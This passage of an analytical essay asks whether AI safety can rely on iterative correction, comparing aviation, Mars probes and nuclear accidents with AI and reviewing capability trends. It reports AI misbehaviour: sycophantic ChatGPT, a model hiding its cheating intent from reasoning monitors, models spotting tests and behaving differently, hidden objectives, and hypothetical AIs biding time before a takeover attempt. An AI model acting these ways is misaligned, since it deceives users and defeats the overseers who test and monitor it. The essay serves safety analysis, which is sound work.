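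Both cases count against LeCun's claim that a better machine is a safer one. The Comet was better than its propeller-driven rivals partly because it flew much higher, which put more strain on its cabin. The engines that reduced the MAX's fuel use also made MCAS necessary. LeCun also told Fridman that General Electric has no separate group for turbojet safety, because safety is part of the whole design. But outside regulators have to approve the engines. American rules require a maker to show that the most dangerous failures will occur no more than about once in ten million hours of running, and no comparable limit applies to AI.

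### Does AI meet the conditions for correction?

The history of aviation suggests five conditions for a correction loop to work:

- People can see the failures.
- The wider system survives them.
- Investigators can trace a failure to its cause.
- The fix arrives before the next failure of the same kind.
- Tests resemble use.

AI has sometimes met most of them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. People posted examples online, and the company began withdrawing the update within days, whereas Boeing took 20 months to get the MAX back into service. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training method that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. It admitted that it had no test for flattery before release and promised to add one.

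Plane crashes are almost impossible to hide, and so are chatbots that insult their users, but an AI that quietly did worse safety research than it could might leave no sign of the problem. Companies also use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can examine them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but developers can't report incidents they don't notice. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun himself says that researchers who don't publish can fool themselves, and that he has seen ideas advance within company laboratories without being challenged.

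Every AI failure so far has left people able to respond, which is why the record looks like aviation's. A failure on the first critical try might not leave people able to respond. Builders of space probes that nobody can repair after launch already have to get them right the first time. Even survivable AI failures can spread further than aircraft failures, because a model's copies share its faults.

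**Tracing the cause.** Investigators could see where the Comet's metal had cracked. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and engineers usually can't point to the ones responsible. They have made some progress. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. However, the teams knew there was something to look for. Even aviation has some trouble with tracing causes. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* mentions the airlines' concern that late accident reports are holding back improvements.

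A company can change a model on its own servers for every user at once, much faster than airlines can modify a fleet, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. After the Comet crashes, de Havilland took four years to bring back a redesigned jet. AI companies may release several new generations of models in that time, and a repair to one may not work on the next.

Correcting an AI model can also make its later failures harder to see, because a model, unlike an aircraft, can learn to conceal them. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI punished a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out of its written reasoning, but often went on cheating.

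AI differs most from aircraft in how hard it is to make tests realistic. The Comet's test section misled its makers by accident, and a wing behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. A language model can pick up clues that it is being tested, as newer models often do, and may then behave differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

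There is some evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. When Anthropic ran one set of automated tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, about 13 per cent of the transcripts included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

The closest precedent in ordinary engineering for AI that behaves differently when tested is Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The company programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model can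 learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A similar remedy is still possible, since companies can monitor AI in real use and compare its behaviour with the test results. They would discover some faults only after release, as airlines did with the Comet, so this approach is acceptable only for systems whose failures people can survive.

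## Space probes and reactors: engineering without a second try

Airlines could ground the Comet and the 737 MAX while engineers fixed them, but nobody can bring back a space probe. Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares building superintelligence (ASI) to launching such a probe. He accepts that engineers learn a great deal from earlier missions and ground tests, but argues that even this, together with an excellent grasp of physics, may not be enough when a failure is final. Two of his examples are American missions to Mars.

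### Viking 1 and Mars Observer

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976, and engineers could change its software by radio. By January 1982, three of its four batteries were storing much less energy than before. Specialists recommended discharging them to a set voltage instead of for a set time, and engineers sent the lander new instructions in November. These overwrote the data it used to point its antenna, and engineers never regained contact.

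Mudgway's report for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (1983), gives the same cause. Some details differ, though none affects Yudkowsky's argument. He writes that the antenna had been pointing at the orbiter, but NASA had switched off the last Viking orbiter in 1980, and the antenna pointed straight at Earth. NASA's mission page and Yudkowsky both date the end of contact to 11 November, while Mudgway dates the faulty command to 19 November.

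The lander's backups support his argument more than his own account does. It had two radio receivers, but one had failed and the other worked only through the main antenna. In January 1982 engineers had added another safeguard that made the lander start transmitting automatically if it received nothing from Earth for about two months. That protected it against a broken receiver, but the transmissions still depended on the program that aimed the antenna. Engineers spent four months calculating where the antenna might be pointing and sending commands at high power. In April 1983 they gave up hope of restoring contact, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), though they planned to listen once more in May.

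Viking 1 was also a great success. It failed six years after its main mission ended in November 1976, when a small staff was running it at low priority. Its loss is good evidence that the means of repair can itself break, but poor evidence that complicated machines fail on their first real attempt, because both Viking landers reached the surface safely and worked. The same applies to Mars Global Surveyor, which had been orbiting Mars for nine years when NASA lost it in November 2006. Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* traces that loss to a software update five months earlier, which contained a mistake that standard procedures had failed to catch.

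Mars Observer is a better example of a failed first attempt. NASA launched it in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Yudkowsky writes that it exploded when its engine restarted. According to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, contact ended earlier, while the probe was pressurising its fuel tanks. Controllers had turned off the transmitter to protect it during this step, so they received no data about the failure. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that investigators considered 60 possible failures. According to NASA's *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks* (1996), oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, had most probably leaked backwards through valves during the flight. The pressure would then have pushed it into the fuel, causing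 the mixture to detonate.

A lesson from earlier spacecraft probably contributed to the accident. According to the American Institute of Physics, NASA had planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, but managers postponed this because other spacecraft had run into trouble after pressurising early. Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures* (2023) adds that the propulsion system came from an Earth satellite and was not designed to wait for months in space. This was a distribution shift, since the system had proved reliable under different conditions. The physics was understood, though, and an engineer who had asked how well the valves would seal for eleven months might have found the problem.

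### How often Mars missions succeed

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mention the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came back. NASA's record at Mars is much better than the two losses suggest.

| NASA's main Mars spacecraft, by launch date | Launched | Succeeded |
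|---|---|---|
| 1964–1975 | 8 | 6 |
| 1992–1999 | 5 | 2 |
| 2001–2020 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 22 | 17 (77 per cent) |

Other countries had less success, especially at first, and about half of all missions to Mars have failed. NASA has probably improved, because with a constant 77 per cent chance of success it would have had only about a one in ten chance of nine successes in a row. But nine launches are too few to tell whether its chance of failure is now one in ten or one in a hundred, a difference that would matter a great deal if a failure could kill everyone.

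NASA improved by learning from lost probes. In 1964 the cover that protected Mariner 3 during launch failed to come off. Engineers built a new kind of cover and launched Mariner 4 three weeks later, and it became the first spacecraft to send back close-up pictures of Mars. In 1999 Mars Climate Orbiter entered the planet's atmosphere instead of going into orbit. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* attributes this to a navigation error. One team had supplied figures in imperial units to software that required metric ones. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board then drew lessons from other failed missions and some successful ones. The people who built each probe had only one try with it, but NASA could always try again with another. Yudkowsky says this himself, but thinks humanity won't have the same chance with superintelligence.

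### Chernobyl and normal accidents

Nuclear reactors are within reach of their operators, but an operator may still have only seconds to correct a mistake. On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl were running a safety test to find out whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They began about ten hours late, with a different shift, because the grid needed power. The reactor's output then fell far below the planned level, and the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it.

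Two features of the design made this extremely dangerous. The cooling water absorbed neutrons, so the reaction sped up whenever water turned to steam. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends. When a fully raised rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and briefly strengthened the reaction there. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, most of the rods started down together, and the reactor exploded within about ten seconds.

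Engineers in Lithuania had noticed the effect of the rods in 1983, while starting up a reactor of the same family. The designers promised changes but hadn't made them by 1986, and Chernobyl's operating instructions contained no warning. So a test had exposed the fault, but nobody acted on the result. After the disaster, engineers modified the rods and added neutron absorbers to the other reactors of this type, several of which still run in Russia. Yudkowsky argues that Chernobyl's engineers had a theory of why the reactor was safe and years of operation without an explosion, and he thinks AI companies understand their systems far less well.

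The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems have complex interactions, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads quickly to the next, with little chance to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. A mistake in one department of a university rarely brings down the rest, because universities are complex but loosely coupled. Perrow thought nuclear power plants were both complex and tightly coupled.

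Perrow's main case was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. He warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds new ways for the parts to interact. The Chernobyl shutdown system is an extreme example.

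Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carrier crews launch and land jets in quick succession on a crowded deck, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers found that crews train constantly, report their own mistakes and let even a junior sailor stop a landing. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear explosion, as the Berkeley group might have expected, but Sagan found so many close calls that he sided mostly with Perrow.

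The research on aircraft carriers is encouraging about dangerous work that people repeat thousands of times, because crews become reliable through practice, including practice with small failures. An AI company that changes its models every few months gets much less practice with any one of them, and none with the first system that could do irreversible harm.

### When trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the researcher John Wentworth asks why the correction loop might fail for AI. He reasons that people will probably survive if the loop works, so safety researchers should concentrate on cases where it doesn't. A fast take-off and a deceptive AI are two such cases, but he thinks there are simpler ones.

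Training an AI may accidentally make its problems harder to see. Wentworth imagines a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers remove the messages, the software fails silently, and the manager thinks it has improved. He expects the same when companies train AI on human approval, because this rewards the AI for mistakes that people overlook. The OpenAI model that learned to leave its cheating out of its written reasoning fits this account, although companies have also used human feedback to fix many real faults.

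People may also not know what to look for. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it and finds that it works. Testing the generator won't show whether the design could be turned into a bomb if nobody thinks to ask that question. Asking the AI for a list of dangers helps only if people can check its reply. Wentworth compares people in this position to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser warns that the powder will explode and another says it is for a harmless ceremony, the lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right.

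Leaded petrol is his example of feedback that comes too late. It made engines run better, and laboratory tests of the fuel could not show what decades of exposure would do to people's brains. The history supports his argument less than he suggests, because here, too, people had a warning and didn't act on it. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned of the wider danger the following year. But the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars did so only in 2021, and a correction that takes a century is of little use even in a slow take-off.

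### How engineers get things right the first time

Some engineers do build machines that work the first time in places where nobody could test them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, spent six years at a firm where colleagues made an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. It worked. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes how such teams do it:

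- They specify exactly what the device has to do.
- They establish the conditions in which it must work, such as the temperatures, vibrations and deliberate attacks it will face.
- They have a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts, including how the parts might fail.
- They run many tests and compare the measurements with the model.

This kind of testing can reveal mistakes even when nothing breaks. If a part survives a vibration test but shakes twice as much as the model predicted, the engineers know they have misunderstood something.

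Byrnes doesn't see how to apply these methods to general AI yet, because nobody can write the specification. Suppose an AI is to found and run a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, since no such business existed. The AI would be valuable because it could work out what to do in situations its makers hadn't imagined. Byrnes still thinks something like these methods is the minimum for a task with no second try. He supposes a specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write one.

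Joshua Achiam of OpenAI disagrees. In posts that Byrnes quotes, he said that good practice from other engineering fields would be enough, and that people worried about extinction had made a terrible mistake by rejecting it. He wanted hundreds of pages describing how AI should behave in various uses and how much error to accept. Byrnes answers that a clever AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it followed only their letter. If it followed their spirit, he says, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

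That reply is a little too quick, because thoughtful people disagree about what counts as a bad thing, and a long document can settle questions that one sentence leaves open. One reader pointed out that AI companies already do much of their safety work by writing ever longer accounts of how a model should behave when someone asks for medical advice or help with a weapon. But Byrnes is right that even an excellent document doesn't make an AI follow it in unfamiliar situations.

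Another reader suggested redundancy. If 99.9 per cent of the AIs in a data centre behave well, people could use those to catch the rest, much as institutions stay fairly reliable with unreliable employees. How well this works depends on whether the AIs fail independently. Suppose each of three AI monitors misses one harmful action in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action one time in a million. But if one harmful action in a thousand exploits a weakness that all the monitors share, the combined failure rate can't fall below one in a thousand, however many monitors the company adds. Viking 1's safeguards had a shared weakness of this kind.

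A third proposal uses the methods of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems. Engineers begin with the outcomes they want to prevent and work out which states of the system would allow those outcomes. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, they make sure the device is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. An AI company could forbid any model from having both access to its own files and an unmonitored internet connection, without specifying everything else the model should do. This partly answers Byrnes, but it works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, which was Wentworth's worry about the fusion generator.

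### A first critical try on a smooth curve

Barak thinks gradual progress gives people many chances. He expects AIs to take on larger jobs step by step, as an employee rises from intern to manager, and their failures to grow with their responsibilities. People would then see serious accidents long before an AI could kill everyone. If things went badly, he writes, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

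Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between failures people can learn from and failures that kill the people who would have learned from them. His 2026 essay illustrates this with the fall of France in 1940. French commanders thought German troops would need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the forests of the Ardennes. The Germans arrived sooner, and continuously, one unit after another. But France couldn't rebuild its defences between the first unit's arrival and the second's.

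A long, smooth take-off could give no warning of a takeover. Suppose an AI's chance of seizing power if it tried starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, and a hostile AI would wait until its chance reached 90 per cent. People would see seven and a half years of good behaviour and then a takeover attempt. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to test whether they can be trusted with a billion, a test that a thief would pass by repaying the ten.

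One reader of Barak's article suggested that a less patient AI might act with only a 10 per cent chance of success, because it expects a stronger AI to replace it soon. If some AIs in the example did this, people would get their first warning after ten months and have another 80 months to respond. How much a gradual take-off helps therefore depends partly on what badly behaved AIs would want and how well they could hide it.

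Barak doubts that a series of models would hide their aims perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Another reader answered that hiding may be easier than taking over. If so, researchers could catch and study deceptive AIs only up to a certain level of ability, and would have to hope their methods still worked at the much higher level where a takeover became possible. A longer gap would be worse, because researchers would have less relevant experience by the end of it.

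### How many corrections fit into a take-off

Byrnes says the debate about gradual and sudden take-off is irrelevant to his argument. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves fairly slowly. Both are right that a slow take-off still has a first critical try, but the length of the take-off affects how well prepared people are for that try.

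Suppose researchers need three months to find a fault, fix it and check the repair. They can make eight corrections if 24 months pass between the first systems with dangerous faults and the first one that could do irreversible harm, but only one if four months pass.

Suppose also that there are ten dangerous faults. Eight show up in the weaker systems, but two appear only once an AI is strong enough to take over. If each correction removes half of the remaining visible faults, one correction leaves four. Eight corrections would almost certainly remove them all, since they leave an average of 8 ÷ 2⁸, or about 0.03. The two hidden faults remain in both cases, so the 20 extra months reduce the total from six to about two. That is a large improvement, but the remaining faults could still be fatal.

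Faster corrections would have the same effect as a longer take-off. If AI helped researchers complete a correction in one month, a four-month take-off would leave time for four. But some steps are hard to speed up, such as watching how people use a new system, and each new generation of models may have new faults.

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky says that all the difficulties could be overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. As an example, he points to a small component of neural networks. For decades researchers used a complicated function that passed on training signals badly, before they adopted a much simpler one that works better. He expects the first critical try to come while people are still using the equivalent of the worse function.

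### How much weaker systems can teach

Christiano answered that list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people have to get AI safety right on the first critical try, but he accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring that they can't learn anything beforehand. He argues that researchers can already study small-scale examples of AI deception, and that companies will train their systems continuously as ability rises, so their methods never have to handle one drastic shift. He adds that AI able to double the pace of AI research should also greatly speed up safety research. He worries more about institutions, because companies can build profitable AI without solving the safety problem, so nothing will force them to solve it in time.

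The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that having only one try isn't alarming in itself. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned. The important questions are how likely failure is and how much people can find out in advance. His example of a difficult first success is the moon landing. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface, so only the last part of the descent was new. The equivalent for AI would be a realistic rehearsal of a chance to take over, which the AI would have to believe was real.

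Carlsmith also thinks people could avoid some critical tries altogether. He distinguishes four situations in which AI would have the power to disempower humanity.

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How people might prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AIs together | They all try, and coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
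| Many AIs separately, within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Harder, because stopping them from coordinating isn't enough |
| Many AIs separately, over a long time | They all seek power at some point | Notice and stop each one before the next acts |

A slower take-off helps most with the last situation. If one AI escapes six months before another, people may regain full control in time to deal with the second, but they probably won't if the escapes are only days apart.

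Sam Marks, who led the Anthropic experiment in which teams searched for a model's hidden aim, wrote in a comment on *Irretrievability* that there is some chance of an irreversible catastrophe at each level of AI ability. He thinks work with weaker systems can substantially lower this chance, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He complains that Yudkowsky points out how such preparation might fail but rarely addresses the best reasons for expecting it to succeed.

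One of the essay's readers says that Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, also argues that the critical situation might not differ from earlier ones in the respects that matter, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a single important difference is probably enough to be fatal. Suppose there are 20 differences, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of defeating the safety measures. The measures then have a 12 per cent chance of surviving them all. If each difference has a 1 per cent chance, that rises to 82 per cent. People who agree on what the differences are can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how dangerous each one is.

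Daniel Kokotajlo, who agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger, treats being a "first try" as a matter of degree. A space capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely is hardly a first try, unlike the first rocket to reach orbit. He expects several critical tries during an intelligence explosion, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. If two tries each had a one in three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 56 per cent. He argues that racing makes this worse, just as driving across a city at 80 miles an hour is far more dangerous than driving at 30. But he also thinks realistic tests could make a try less of a first, and monitoring and several layers of defence could make it less critical.

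Both sides accept that there will probably be a first critical try and that weaker systems teach something about it, but they disagree about how much. Yudkowsky's space probes can't settle this, because they show that lessons sometimes fail to carry over, and the later Mars missions show that lessons often carry over. He is also pessimistic because NASA's engineers began with designs that known physics implied should work, and he thinks AI researchers have no equivalent. He compares their position to that of a good aerospace engineer asked to build a contagious virus that made people immortal. He thinks the engineer would refuse, however many safety procedures were in place, because nobody knows what a working one would look like.

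Researchers could measure how well lessons carry over between existing systems. Before training a new system, they could use earlier ones to predict how often it will cheat or deceive, then compare the prediction with what it does, as Byrnes's engineers compare their tests with a model. Repeated wrong predictions would be a strong reason to slow down. A run of accurate ones would support Christiano and Marks, though less strongly for the first AI able to take over, since no earlier system would have had that opportunity.

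## AI's own record: jumps and trends in measured ability

AI researchers have tested their systems for decades, and the results are more direct evidence about AI than the history of ships, bombs or spacecraft. The results cover only systems that people built mostly by themselves, and none that could have taken over the world. Still, if AI had often leapt ahead from one system to the next, another leap would be more plausible.

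### AlphaGo and emergent abilities

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, about ten years earlier than many experts had expected. An earlier version had won 494 of its 495 games against other Go programs. This was a jump over its rivals, but money may explain much of it, as with the *Great Eastern*. DeepMind had far more staff and computing power than the small teams behind earlier programs. AlphaGo also improved in stages, and the version that beat Lee was much stronger than the one that had beaten the European champion five months before.

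In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, listed abilities, such as three-digit addition, that small language models lacked and that seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University argued that most of these jumps came from the way the tests were scored. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the scores rose smoothly with model size.

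Suppose an AI must get all 50 steps of a task right to complete it. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing the task is its accuracy on each step raised to the power of 50.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 93 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| 96 per cent | 13.0 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 60.5 per cent |

Accuracy on a single step rises by three percentage points with each row. The first rise adds about two points to the chance of completing the task, and the last adds nearly 48. Somebody who saw only the completion rates would think AI had made a breakthrough. Single-step accuracy is better for predicting progress, but the completion rate matters more to anybody who needs the whole task done.

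The same arithmetic shows why AI can take on much longer tasks once it makes fewer mistakes. At 90 per cent accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row, at 99 per cent about 69, and at 99.9 per cent about 693. Real AI agents also notice and correct some of their mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is a measure of how long such tasks can get. METR pays programmers and other specialists, who have about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. It then has an AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

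chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI has a one in two chance of success. If β is 0.6 and the horizon is 12 hours, the AI completes four in five tasks only when they are as short as about 1.2 hours, but it still completes one in five tasks of 120 hours.

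The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer in the first days of a job. An experienced employee might need much less time.

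In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

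| Published | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model at the time | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The tasks changed along the way, so small differences mean little. The largest apparent step is from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, when the time horizon rose about two and a half times in two months. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the horizon for Opus 4.5. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025. At that rate, the rise would have taken nearly six months, so Opus 4.6 was about four months early.

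Even those four months may not be real. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons in March using only the tasks it had never published, and the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' figures changed by less than 10 per cent. With the lower figure, the rise from Opus 4.5 corresponds to a doubling time of about three and a half months, and the jump disappears. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the published tasks, and METR suspects that a few of those tasks happened to suit the model.

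A few tasks can make such a difference because METR had only about 230 at the time, none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often makes the estimated horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that one person's time on a task is within about a factor of three of the true figure in only four cases out of five. By May, METR was warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

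The doubling time is much more certain than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have hired better people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an average specialist and make the trend look too slow.

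A tenfold increase in time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A modest improvement could therefore raise an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour.

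### A steeper trend or a single step

METR's time-horizon trend has become steeper without a jump. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By late 2026 it was about 110. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might bring a leap to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress that year came without a very large jump.

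*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, attributed the faster growth in the time horizon to reinforcement learning, in which companies train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when companies could no longer multiply their spending on this method so quickly. In November 2026 the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year.

At a doubling time of 135 days, a ten-year jump by AI Impacts' standard would require growth of about 130-million-fold (27 doublings) in one step. A model that arrived a year early would be more than six times ahead of the trend. That would fall far short of the standard, but it might still leave governments and safety researchers badly unprepared.

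The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability by finding the values that best fit the scores. It can then compare two models that were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Epoch found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

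Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had sped up in general and found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. On a fourth measure, a test of unusual machine learning problems that models must solve without outside tools, progress had not sped up in the same way. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for that test, too little to be confident.

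In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, which made it important to distinguish a steeper trend from a single step. Commenting on the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could also fit a single step, in which Anthropic made a one-off gain with Claude Mythos, a new line of models, and then continued at its old pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

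In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. dprkay suspected that two of the unreleased models were versions of public ones, because they had the same dates and their scores differed by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. If so, the graph has fewer independent points than it appears to.

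A few months of data can't easily show whether a larger model has produced a one-off jump or the rate of progress has increased, but the two soon lead to different scores. Suppose a company's score has been rising by 15 points a year. A jump of 7 points followed by the old rate would put it 14.5 points higher after six months, and so would a new rate of 29 points a year with no jump. After two years, the score would be 37 points higher in the first case and 58 in the second. Only the faster rate would be a sign that AI is helping to speed up its own development.

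### Test scores and real work

All these measures favour tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such tasks, but a doubling time is hard to estimate when only people can judge the improvement.

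Epoch found a similar gap when it gave six models tasks from its own work. The two best, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly equal on Epoch's index. But Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher on these tasks, and that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models with the same index score can therefore differ a good deal in usefulness, and the index could rise smoothly while ability at some kind of work jumps or doesn't improve at all.

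In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the computer scientist Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to examine its "horizon", the length of task it completes four times out of five. Test scores for the same models implied horizons 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than test-based forecasts implied.

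Some of this gap may come from jobs that no AI could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15 per cent of requests are hopeless, perhaps because of wrong instructions or a missing file. To succeed at 80 per cent of all requests, the AI must then succeed at 94 per cent of the others. With METR's curve and a β of 0.6, this makes the horizon ten times shorter. That is too little to explain a gap of 33 or 41 times, and people who use AI at work have to deal with hopeless requests anyway. Still, a fairly small difference in reliability can produce a large difference in horizons.

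### Mathematics in 2026

The best evidence for a jump comes from mathematics. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal scores in a contest for school students. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in six months, which is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 and well above the previous one-year record of four.

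These figures allow a rough version of AI Impacts' calculation. Mathematicians had resolved at most 31 such problems in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or 0.91 a year. At that rate, 32 more would have taken at least 35 years. Subtracting the six months that passed leaves at least 34 years, enough for a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard.

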